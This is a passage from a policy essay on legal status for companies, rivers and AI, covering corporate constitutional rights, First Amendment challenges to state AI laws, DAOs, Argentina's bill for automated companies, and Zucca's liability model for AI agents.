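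In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to paying for employees' insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The Court held that companies with a few owners could claim a religious exemption, and said that companies are given rights to protect the people in them. This right came from a federal statute, so Congress could remove it by majority vote, which it cannot do with the constitutional rights in the other cases.

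Courts have considered each right separately and haven't given companies every right that people have. Since 1906, companies have been able to object to unreasonable searches, but they cannot vote or refuse to hand over documents on the ground that the documents would incriminate them.

### Elections after Citizens United

Before 2010, federal law and nearly half the states banned companies and unions from spending their own money on advertisements for or against candidates. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United* ended those bans, though companies still cannot give money directly to federal candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court relied on the ruling to remove limits on donations to groups that campaign independently of candidates, which became known as super PACs. Rich people could already buy advertisements themselves, but now they could pool unlimited amounts through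 these groups.

Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, studied elections to the lower houses of state legislatures. They used the difference-in-differences method to compare states whose bans had fallen with states that had never had one. The ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a race by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states.

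The ruling may not explain all of that difference, because several states with bans were in the Midwest, where Republicans made large gains in 2010, partly for reasons unrelated to campaign money. La Raja and Schaffner (2014), in *The Effects of Campaign Finance Spending Bans on Electoral Outcomes*, studied decades of elections before the ruling and found that bans on corporate spending had made little difference to who won. Both findings could be right, because super PACs did not exist in the earlier period. If so, the larger effect came from a change that also freed individual donors, not just from companies' right to speak.

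Evidence about who paid supports the same conclusion. *Independent Spending in State Supreme Court Elections After Citizens United* found that spending on judges' elections rose significantly after 2010, but that pro-business groups appeared to become less active while pro-union groups became much more active. Weissman (2020) told a congressional committee that 25 people accounted for almost half of all super PAC spending since the ruling. In the 2024 elections, 100 billionaire donors gave $2.6 billion, nearly a fifth of all spending, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025). The institute's full report (2025), which is critical of the ruling, adds that over 80% of billionaires' spending that year went through channels that were illegal before the ruling.

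The share that came from publicly traded companies is harder to establish. CED's *How was Campaign Finance Affected after Citizens United?* notes that nonprofit groups do not have to disclose all the money they raise and spend, so some corporate money goes unreported. The disclosed money comes largely from individuals. A company with customers and shareholders in both parties has a reason to avoid open campaigning, and it can lobby lawmakers instead.

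Election spending can weaken regulation without any company going to court. The Roosevelt Institute says that policy became more favourable to business in states whose election spending laws were struck down. AI developers' allies already spend on elections, and they can do so without AI having any rights. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in initial commitments.

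### Which regulations fell

Businesses have won many free-speech cases. *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment* (Coates, 2015) found that companies had increasingly displaced individuals as the direct beneficiaries of free-speech rights. LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States* counted ten lawsuits by NetChoice, a technology trade association, against state laws mostly on social media and children's safety. NetChoice won temporary injunctions, which put a law on hold, in nine of them. But NetChoice chooses which laws to challenge, so its 90% success rate would not apply to a randomly chosen state law, and a temporary injunction leaves the final decision open.

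A company's chances depend heavily on which test the judge applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three for laws that make companies disclose information:

| Test | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
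| The *Zauderer* test | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome | The law usually survives |

Until recently, courts applied only the third test to most factual disclosures. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was controversial. Lower courts then treated less political subjects as controversial too, and struck down warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and from the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risks. A federal appeals court also blocked Californian laws that required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech, and online services to assess the risks they posed to children. But in 2019 the same court upheld a city's rule requiring shops to tell customers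 about radiation guidelines for mobile phones.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges distrust laws that make a company judge its own product, and are more willing to accept laws that make it explain how the product works. If they are right, some of the laws that matter most for AI safety are also the most open to constitutional challenge. A developer can list the sources of its training data without giving an opinion, but assessing whether its model might help someone build a weapon requires a judgment on which scientists may well disagree.

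In 2012, a federal appeals court relied on *Sorrell* in overturning the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for uses that regulators had not approved. Unlike Vermont's law, the rules behind his prosecution were part of a decades-old system of drug regulation and did not concern data about doctors. The case illustrates what worried Breyer, although regulators can still act against false or misleading promotion.

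### The religious exemption

Far fewer companies seem to have wanted the right that Hobby Lobby won. When the government let companies with religious objections hand contraceptive coverage over to their insurers in 2015, it estimated that 87 would do so, based on the number that had sued. In 2017, it created a broader exemption that employers could use without notifying the government, so there is no complete count. In 2018, officials estimated that the exemption would affect at most about 126,000 women, out of the tens of millions whose insurance had to include contraception.

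The contraception exemption probably attracted few companies because it saved them little money. Covering contraception costs insurers about as much as it saves them on pregnancies, so only employers with a sincere objection had much reason to drop the coverage. A successful free-speech challenge, by contrast, can spare a company the entire cost of complying with a rule. AI companies would also be more likely to use a right that saved them money.

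### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, could apply to AI in several ways. A developer might argue that it expresses itself through the way it trains a model, and users might argue that they have a right to read what the model produces. At a September 2026 panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice compared the users' claim to Americans' right to read Aristotle, who never had First Amendment rights himself. Barthold described an AI model as a tool of speech, like a video camera, and did not suggest that it had rights itself.

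In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over a boy's suicide, Character.AI's lawyers relied on the First Amendment rights of its users rather than the company's own. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes that this let the company avoid admitting that it was the publisher of the chatbot's words, which could have hurt it in other cases, such as defamation suits.

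In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. Courthouse News quotes her as saying that the company had compared chatbots with protected media without showing *how* they were alike. She allowed claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. In a footnote, she wrote that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Goldman calls the footnote a strawman, because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot and the companies had rights of their own.

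Opponents of protection argue that speech requires someone who means to express something. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a language model produces text by statistical methods and has no such intention. Peter Salib, who supports private-law rights for AI, also thinks its outputs are not protected speech, according to Quartz. The digital-rights group EFF replies that people make expressive choices when they build and use chatbots. It warns that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. This is a strong objection to denying all protection, but it does not mean that every safety rule for chatbots is censorship. A law requiring age checks, for example, need not favour any political view, though courts may still find that it restricts speech.

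No higher court ruled on the question in *Garcia*. Character Technologies sought permission to appeal immediately, with support from the free-speech group FIRE (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*), but the court refused (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*). In January 2026, the company and Google agreed in principle to settle this and similar lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Other defendants have since used the same First Amendment defence. In a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, a widow is arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan his attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

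### Developers against state AI laws

Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in using free speech against AI regulation. It has challenged laws in three states.

| Law | What it demands | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Developers publish summaries of their training data | In force after a judge refused to block it in March; xAI has appealed |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Companies guard against discrimination by AI in hiring and other decisions | Repealed; a replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
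| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Companies stop users from making realistic fake nudes of identifiable people | On hold since an appeals court's order of 2 October |

In California, the judge applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also threaten California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading developers to publish their safety plans. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer supporting California, thought xAI would probably lose, but added that repeated requests for injunctions can leave states unsure whether their laws are in force, even if the companies eventually lose.

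Not every developer has joined in. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with AB 2013, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. A company may prefer to comply because suing costs money and can make customers think the company has something to hide. So although a constitutional right gives developers a way to challenge a law, how many use it depends on their other interests.

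Colorado changed its AI law before any court had ruled on whether it violated free speech. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the state wanted to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. The US Justice Department filed a similar complaint two weeks later. xAI and the state then agreed to postpone the main dispute until the state had new rules or a new law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The lawsuit probably put pressure on legislators, but it was not the only cause of the repeal. Legislators had already delayed the law twice, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, and the governor had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's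 *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos is the clearest case of a developer stopping a law that was already in force. The state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service to make such an image, so a service whose filters missed 100 images could owe $50 million. A trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The appeals court then put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections", and it has sued users who it says got around them.

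Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, explains that Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, so the appeal may settle whether a state must prove that an AI company knew about the harm or was careless. If xAI wins on that ground, Minnesota could still pass a law against companies that knowingly allow such images, but it would lose the financial pressure that strict liability puts on them to find better filters.

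### What legal status for AI would add

xAI brought all three cases in its own name. It didn't need its Grok chatbot to have any rights, and the same is true of companies that use these rights to resist a government for other reasons. Quartz describes a lawsuit in which Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could not force it to build tools it found unconscionable, because this would be compelled speech. A developer's constitutional rights can therefore protect its safety limits as well as its freedom from regulation.

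Legal status for AI would matter more when neither the developer nor the user can claim the words as their own, because if a chatbot were a person with free-speech rights, the company would not need to find a human speaker. A similar question came up in the 1980s, when the owners of a talking cat called Blackie went to court over having to pay for a business licence. The judges said in a footnote that the cat was not a person with free-speech rights, and that its owners did not need to assert its rights because "Blackie can clearly speak for himself". Garcia's lawyers cited the case in their lawsuit against Character.AI, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The company replied that a joke about a cat had no bearing on the rights of listeners.

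AI systems might also gain rights that developers cannot exercise on their behalf. If a state ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, the developer could object that it was losing valuable property, but it might comply, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with California's disclosure law. A model with its own right to a fair procedure could contest the order even if its developer didn't, so settling with the company might not end the case. Such rights would constrain developers less than regulators, because constitutional rights mostly restrain governments. A free-speech right alone would not stop a private company from retraining its own model.

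It's unclear whether courts would grant AI such rights. The argument that companies are associations of citizens does not apply to an AI system, which has no members. But the history of corporate rights is a reason not to rely on a legislature's original intentions. States made companies legal persons mainly so that they could do business, and judges later gave companies constitutional rights that the states had not chosen to grant. A legislature that let AI systems own property and make contracts could specify that they had no other rights, but federal courts could still decide that the Constitution gave them more. For the same reason, state bans on AI personhood, even Utah's, could not stop the Supreme Court from recognising a constitutional right for AI.

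## Companies run by software, from Wyoming to Argentina

Legislatures have been more willing to let software run a company than to make the software itself a legal person. The company is the legal person, and code or an AI system makes some or all of its decisions. Wyoming has allowed a version of this since 2021, and Argentina's government proposed another in May 2026. A proposal to grant AI legal personhood directly had already failed in Europe.

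### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider who should pay when robots cause damage. Its resolution listed options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The most radical option was to make the most sophisticated robots, in the long term, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

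More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because a company has people directing it. One signatory, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. But the German engineering association VDMA, whose members include robot makers, had told Reuters in 2016 that the plan would be bureaucratic and would hold back robotics. Manufacturers did not campaign for the protection that critics assumed they wanted, though they may have disliked this proposal less than the others in the package, since registration and insurance would have cost them money.

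In 2019, a group of liability experts advising the Commission gave a better reason for dropping the idea. An electronic person would need money of its own, or nobody could collect damages from it. Victims could then collect no more than it had, and they would try to sue the people behind the robot anyway. The group concluded that existing people and companies could bear the liability. In October 2020, the Parliament agreed that AI systems did not need legal personality.

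### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software could get much the same position without any new law. His *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, an American type of business owned by its "members". The members can write almost any rules into its operating agreement, and courts will generally enforce them.

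In Bayern's method, someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides. She gives the company some money or property, then resigns. The company still exists, the agreement still binds it, and no human has the right to overrule the program.

Many state laws, however, dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period, often 90 days. Bayern answers that some of these laws let the operating agreement say otherwise, and that where they don't, two companies controlled by the same program could each become the other's only member, so both would always have one. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that judges would not read company statutes in a way their drafters plainly never intended. He is probably right about a scheme this contrived, particularly if someone had been hurt, but the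 argument remains largely untested.

It also matters less for ordinary businesses than it first appears. A developer that wants an AI system to run a company can remain the company's member, follow the system's decisions and collect the profits, which it would lose by resigning. The people with the most reason to resign are those who don't want to be linked to the company, and Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the form would attract criminals for that reason.

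### Wyoming's blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with digital tokens. Its rules are programs called smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. If the members vote to pay a supplier, the program can make the payment without a treasurer. Most DAOs have used fixed code rather than AI, but both raise the legal question of who is responsible when nobody is in charge.

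Wyoming's 2021 law let a DAO register as a kind of LLC, which protects token holders from the DAO's debts. Its founders could choose to make it "algorithmically managed", as long as someone could still update the smart contracts. A DAO must publish an identifier for those contracts, and it dissolves if it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year.

Many of the largest DAOs did not register, even though registration offered limited liability. LLC law suits companies with a modest number of known members who share profits, but a large DAO may have thousands of anonymous token holders who come and go daily. Many DAOs instead set up foundations in places such as the Cayman Islands to sign contracts for them. Registration also did not protect DAOs from federal securities law. American CryptoFed, the first DAO to register in Wyoming, was in a dispute with the Securities and Exchange Commission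 over its tokens within months.

In 2024, Wyoming added a nonprofit form for groups of at least 100 members. Uniswap, one of the biggest DAOs, voted to adopt it the following year. Wyoming's experience suggests that a new legal form attracts few users if its conditions are awkward and similar forms are available elsewhere, even when it offers valuable protection.

Utah and Tennessee deny personhood to AI by statute, but both have also passed laws recognising DAOs as companies. A Utah legislator who voted for the ban on AI personhood to stop companies from using machines to avoid responsibility may not have noticed how much the state's earlier DAO law allowed.

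### Unregistered organisations in court

The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading service, did something close to what the liability-shield prediction describes. An ordinary company ran the service until August 2021, when the founders transferred control to a DAO, later called Ooki. One of them told token holders that if regulators then asked the founders to comply with the law, the founders could do nothing, because the community would be in control.

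The plan failed. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, fined the old company and its founders $250,000 for running an illegal trading business. It also sued the DAO, which did not defend itself. In June 2023, a federal court held that the DAO was a "person" under the relevant statute and ordered it to pay about $640,000 and shut down.

Users brought a separate lawsuit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, after a hacker tricked one of the service's developers and stole about $55 million. In March 2023, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership. Each general partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a token holder could in principle owe far more than her tokens were worth. In 2024, another judge in California applied the same reasoning to Lido, a much larger DAO, and allowed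 claims against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to run it.

These rulings came at an early stage and did not order any token holder to pay, but they show that courts will not treat an organisation as beyond the law merely because software runs it. Under the old rules, handing control to code increased the risk to the people involved. Registration would reduce that risk for token holders, though a founder would still be liable for her own negligence.

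As with ordinary companies, the case for limited liability is stronger for someone who bought $50 of tokens and never voted than for an investment firm that helps run the organisation, but Wyoming's law protects both equally.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sees *Sarcuni* as evidence that existing law cannot accommodate autonomous organisations, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. El Cronista explains that current Argentine law requires a company's members to be humans or legal persons represented by humans.

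On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for a new general companies law. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* describes two relevant types of company. An automated company operates through algorithms or AI agents, needs no employees, and must include the word "Automated" in its name. A Decentralised Autonomous Operational Company is a version of the DAO, with special rules for smart contracts and blockchains.

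Reports disagree about whether the original draft required a responsible human. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the DAO needed a human legal representative and a human promoter (the person who sets it up) with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026) reported that the draft did not require a responsible human.

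The draft supports Stanciuc on the DAO. Article 260 requires human administrators, whose names must appear in the public register. The conflict probably arises because iProfesional treats the DAO and the automated company as the same thing, while article 260 is in a chapter that covers only DAOs. That chapter divides responsibility as follows.

| Who is liable | For what | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Its debts and the harm it causes, including harm from its code | Its own assets |
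| Its human administrators | Harm from their intentional wrongdoing, abuse of their powers, or breach of the law, the company's rules or its instructions | Nothing for accidents in which they broke no rule |
| Its promoter | Obligations taken on while setting up the DAO | Ends towards outsiders once the DAO is properly registered |

Requiring a company to have a human representative therefore doesn't by itself make that person pay for its losses. Suppose a registered DAO with $50,000 in assets has a fault in its code and loses $5 million of its customers' money. The customers can collect $50,000. The administrator owes them nothing more unless he broke a rule, and the promoter's liability for setting up the DAO has already ended. The customers are roughly where they would be with any small company. The draft mainly extended existing limits on liability to businesses that might have nobody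 else to sue, such as a careless employee.

### Objections in the Senate

According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026), the hardest legal problem is how to attribute intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators. To decide whether a company was negligent, a court usually looks at what its managers knew and did. In an automated company, the equivalent evidence may be in the code. The draft would let officials ask a DAO how its technology works, but they would need a court order to see any part that counted as intellectual property or a trade secret.

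Oscar Soria, co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, went further, calling legal personality for an autonomous AI "irresponsible" and "dangerous" in an interview for *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026). The bill gives personality to the company and treats the AI as its tool, so his description isn't quite accurate. But if an AI system makes every decision, that distinction does little to help an injured customer. The senate of Corrientes province objected that the bill might interfere with provincial powers (Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes, *Resolución Nº 14*).

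Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think companies run by software would be less safe, as Ybarra reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). He might be right about the quality of their decisions, since software can be more careful than a tired manager. His argument is weaker on incentives, because safety also depends on how much the owners spend on testing and supervision, and they will spend less if somebody else bears the losses.

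Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reports that debate on the bill stalled and then resumed on 11 August. At a hearing that week, Patricia Bullrich, the government's leader in the Senate, clashed with Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer who used to run the Buenos Aires companies registry. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) reports that the automated company was among the most criticised parts of the bill.

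On 19 August, Bullrich announced that the governing bloc would change the bill so that automated companies would have a responsible person. She said the aim was "concrete, physical, human" control, so that responsibility would not disappear if one of these companies caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) attributed the change to the objections of the preceding weeks.

The details she gave were less demanding than that. iProfesional quotes her as saying that the managing body should include at least one legal person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so unless the final wording requires a human being, or a company with enough money, an owner could appoint a second company with few assets to be responsible for the first. The change also leaves open whether the responsible person would pay for any harm the company did or only for failures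 of supervision.

The bill was still in committee on 27 September, when Pessarini's article appeared. Members of the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, have a rival proposal, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. It would also provide for automated companies and DAOs, but it adds rules on identifying the real owners, human responsibility and protection for outsiders. Both sides accept that software may run a company, and they disagree mostly about who is responsible for it.

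The bill has therefore not reached adoption, the first of the four stages, although it would create an instrumental status and has a president's support. Business support makes such a status easier to propose, but it doesn't stop people who expect to bear the losses from opposing it.

### What Delaware is considering

Delaware's plan for an AI-run entity, which Hoel and Aguirre mention, is at an earlier stage. In July 2025, the legislature asked the state's AI commission to help design a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI agents under official supervision with some rules relaxed. A sandbox doesn't itself create a new kind of legal person.

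Delaware law already partly allows AI-run companies. A corporation's directors must be human, but an LLC needs no board, and its operating agreement can require a manager to follow a program's advice. A new legal form for AI-run companies would mainly remove the need for that human or corporate manager, and the uncertainty about whether the manager was negligent to follow the program.

An entity of this kind would matter beyond Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide whether its owners must pay its debts. A developer in California could therefore use a Delaware entity without waiting for California to approve. LoPucki expected competition between states to make algorithmic companies hard to prevent, because each state earns fees from the companies that register there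 while most of the harm falls elsewhere.

### One activity, many companies

The Argentine debate has concentrated on finding one responsible person for each company, which may be the wrong unit for assigning responsibility. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) presents a model by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and a separate pool of assets. Zucca asks when such a grant is compatible with efficient care, which means that someone takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

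His first point is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. In an invented example, a business uses 100 AI agents. Each has a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 million accident, independently of the others, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A precaution costing $40,000 per agent, or $4 million in all, would prevent the accidents. The owner has $20 million to invest in the business.

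If one company runs all 100 agents, it can pay in full for up to two accidents. It expects to pay about $9 million a year, so it buys the precaution. If the owner instead splits the same agents and total assets among 100 companies with $200,000 each, no company can lose more than that amount. Together they expect to pay $200,000 a year, and the precaution is no longer worthwhile.

A minimum capital requirement for each company does not solve this. If the law demands $1 million per company, the owner can use the same $20 million to form 20 companies with five agents each. Their combined expected payment is just under $1 million, still well below the $4 million cost of the precaution. This illustrates Zucca's finding that even entities of a few units preserve most of the liability shield.

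Argentina's bill would make it easy to split a business into many companies. Marval notes that it would allow single-member companies of any type, and that such a company could be the sole member of others. The bill would also forbid registries to restrict or add conditions to what the law allows, so a registry that noticed 100 near-identical companies probably couldn't impose its own capital rule on them.

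### One defect in every copy

Zucca's second point, which is more specific to AI, is that the 100 agents may all be copies of one model, so a defect in it can make them fail together. Suppose such a failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $1 billion of damage at once. The expected harm is still $10 million a year, but the owner's share of it changes.

| How the owner divides $20 million | Expected payment if accidents are independent | Expected payment if all agents share one defect |
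|---|---|---|
| One company, 100 agents | $9.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 20 companies, five agents each | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| 100 companies, one agent each | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |

Combining the companies into one large company protects victims when accidents are independent, because a large company rarely has more accidents in a year than it can pay for. It doesn't help when the accidents come from a shared defect, because the company then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes fifty times what it has in the other year.

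Deployers would also have trouble fixing the defect, since they did not train the model. The developer could find it once and repair every copy. But the deployers in this example lose only $200,000 a year on average from the defect, so that is the most they would pay for a model without it. If the developer needs to spend $4 million on testing to find the defect, its customers will not cover the cost. Whether it does the testing then depends on what it would have to pay after an accident, which Zucca says is only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules.

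Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans, bundles them and sells the bundle to investors. A bank that has sold its loans has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. The developer is like the bank, and victims are like the investors who lose money only after other investors' money has run out, except that victims cannot demand a higher return for the risk.

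Regulators require those who securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the risk. In the example, deployers could pay $20 million of the $1 billion, leaving $980 million unpaid. A developer that had to cover 5% of the unpaid amount would expect to pay about $490,000 a year, and would still skip the $4 million of testing.

Zucca concludes that the developer must bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. A smaller share might be enough if testing were a single yes-or-no decision, but developers can do slightly more or less of it. Suppose a final round of tests costs $900,000 and reduces expected harm by $1 million. The round is worth running, but a developer that bears 80% of the harm would save only $800,000 by running it, so it would skip it.

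Zucca finds that a developer must bear the full harm, including the part deployers could have paid, if nobody outside the company can observe its safety work. This is probably because deployers will pay extra for a safer model only if they can tell it is safer. If they can't, their potential losses give the developer no reason to improve it.

### Zucca's remedies

Zucca proposes three changes. Courts should add together the liability of all entities under common control, so that splitting a business no longer protects its owner. Developers should be liable for harm caused by defects in their models and should hold capital to pay for it. Regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether a company could survive its losses.

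The first remedy is not enough alone, as the table shows. Adding up the companies' liability moves the owner from the bottom of the middle column back to the top, where the precaution is worth taking again. It changes nothing in the right-hand column, where only the developer's liability can make a difference.

His warning about capital rules applies to the EU's standard for insurers, which must hold enough capital to get through a year with 99.5% probability. Under a similar rule, the developer would have to hold capital against a shared failure with a 0.6% annual chance. At 0.4%, it could ignore the failure and still meet the standard, although the expected harm is $4 million a year. Cutting the risk from 0.6% to 0.4% would therefore greatly reduce the developer's capital requirement, but cutting it further would not reduce the requirement at all.

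The model probably overstates how careless a large developer would be. A company whose product caused $1 billion of damage would lose customers even if it owed nothing, and that concern already motivates some testing. Zucca's remedies would also be hard to apply to a developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download, because it may have little money and no contact with the model's users. Courts would have to separate defects in the AI model from misuse by deployers. If they held the developer liable for both, deployers would have less reason to supervise their agents.

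Compulsory insurance, which worked for small oil producers in Texas, would be harder here. An insurer that covers many drillers can expect only a few blowouts a year and pay for them out of everyone's premiums. An insurer that covered all 100 agents at a fair price would collect about $10 million a year but might face a $1 billion claim in the first year. It would need large reserves or other insurers to share the risk, and those insurers would have to check that they were not already covering other businesses that used the same model.

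## What the cases share and how far they carry over to AI

Rivers, apes and companies have gained very different legal statuses, but each status had to pass the same four stages before it could change what anyone did. The table gives the last stage each status passed. For a status that benefits its users, such as limited liability, passing the enforcement stage means people used it and courts respected it.

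| Case | Purpose | Who can enforce it | Who pays | Who gains | Last stage passed | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's constitution | Protective | Anyone | Mining companies and the state | Forests and their neighbours | Change in conduct | Two companies left Los Cedros; no visible effect on national deforestation |
| Bolivia's Mother Earth laws | Protective | Nobody has managed to | Nobody so far | Nobody so far | Legal challenge | None known |
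| Atrato | Protective | Community guardians and a ministry | The state | Communities, which have more say in plans | Enforcement | Some officials consult locally; illegal mining has spread |
| Rivers of Bangladesh | Protective | A commission that can only advise | Riverside residents, who lost homes | Few people so far | Enforcement | Evictions; none known by factories |
| Ganges and Yamuna | Protective | Officials, until July 2017 | Unclear | Nobody | Adoption | None |
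| Whanganui | Protective | A two-person guardian and permit officials | The Crown and new permit applicants | Whanganui iwi | Change in conduct | Consultants involve Māori earlier; existing users carry on |
| Mar Menor | Protective | Committees, citizens' groups and municipalities | Convicted farmers | The state, which received the compensation in one case | Enforcement | None known by farmers |
| Lake Erie | Protective | The city and its residents, until 2020 | Farmers, had the law survived | Nobody | Adoption | None |
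| Animals in US courts | Protective | Nobody | Both sides, in legal costs | Nobody | None | No court-ordered moves |
| Two apes in Argentina | Protective | Campaigners' lawyers | Public zoos | The two apes | Change in conduct | Both apes moved to sanctuaries |
| Limited liability | Instrumental | Owners | Injured people, lenders and taxpayers | Owners | Change in conduct | Toxic emissions rose 5% to 9% when parent companies gained protection |
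| Corporate constitutional rights | Instrumental | Companies | People whom the blocked rules protected | Companies and political donors | Change in conduct | Outside election spending rose; courts blocked some rules |
| Wyoming's DAO companies | Instrumental | Token holders | Creditors and injured people | Token holders | Enforcement | Many large DAOs stayed away |
| Europe's electronic persons | Instrumental | Nobody | Accident victims, according to critics | Manufacturers, according to critics | None | None |
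| Argentina's automated companies | Instrumental | Owners | Customers, once the company's money runs out | Owners | Still before Congress | None yet |

The evidence in the last column varies in strength. The site visits, interviews and court records behind the river and ape cases could easily miss a small effect on polluters. The Superfund figure of 5% to 9% is stronger evidence, but it measures the effect of a liability rule, not of personhood.

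### Do owners respond faster to a status that benefits them?

Owners will probably act faster on a legal status that benefits them than on one that restrains them. The two oldest corporate cases fit this pattern. Subsidiaries polluted more within a few years of the 1998 ruling that protected their parent companies, and a court cleared the way for super PACs two months after *Citizens United*. By contrast, Ecuador's constitution had been in force for 13 years before anyone had to leave Los Cedros because of it.

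The newer company forms are exceptions. Many large DAOs ignored Wyoming's offer, and a German association that includes robot makers criticised the European plan that contained electronic personhood. In Argentina, the bill has not yet passed despite the president's support.

Los Cedros took effect unusually quickly for a protective status, with the mining companies leaving within about a month of the ruling. Most of the delay with protective statuses comes before the ruling, while someone raises the money to sue and finds a judge willing to apply the law. Owners can skip the lawsuit when a status benefits them, but they seek one only if it gives them something they can't get more easily another way.

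### Orders against identifiable projects

Protective statuses have mostly worked where a court or permit authority could order a known party to stop a particular project. In Los Cedros, the companies fully obeyed the order to leave, but the ministry never rewrote its permit rules. In October 2023, another Ecuadorian judge annulled a decision that let a hydroelectric project take water from the Alambí River (Hale, 2025, *"Mother Nature" Has Legal Rights In Ecuador*). Bangladesh also fits this pattern, though with a less happy result. The Stockholm Environment Institute notes that only one of the court's 17 directives gave the river commission a definite task of its own, and that order led to the evictions along the Turag.

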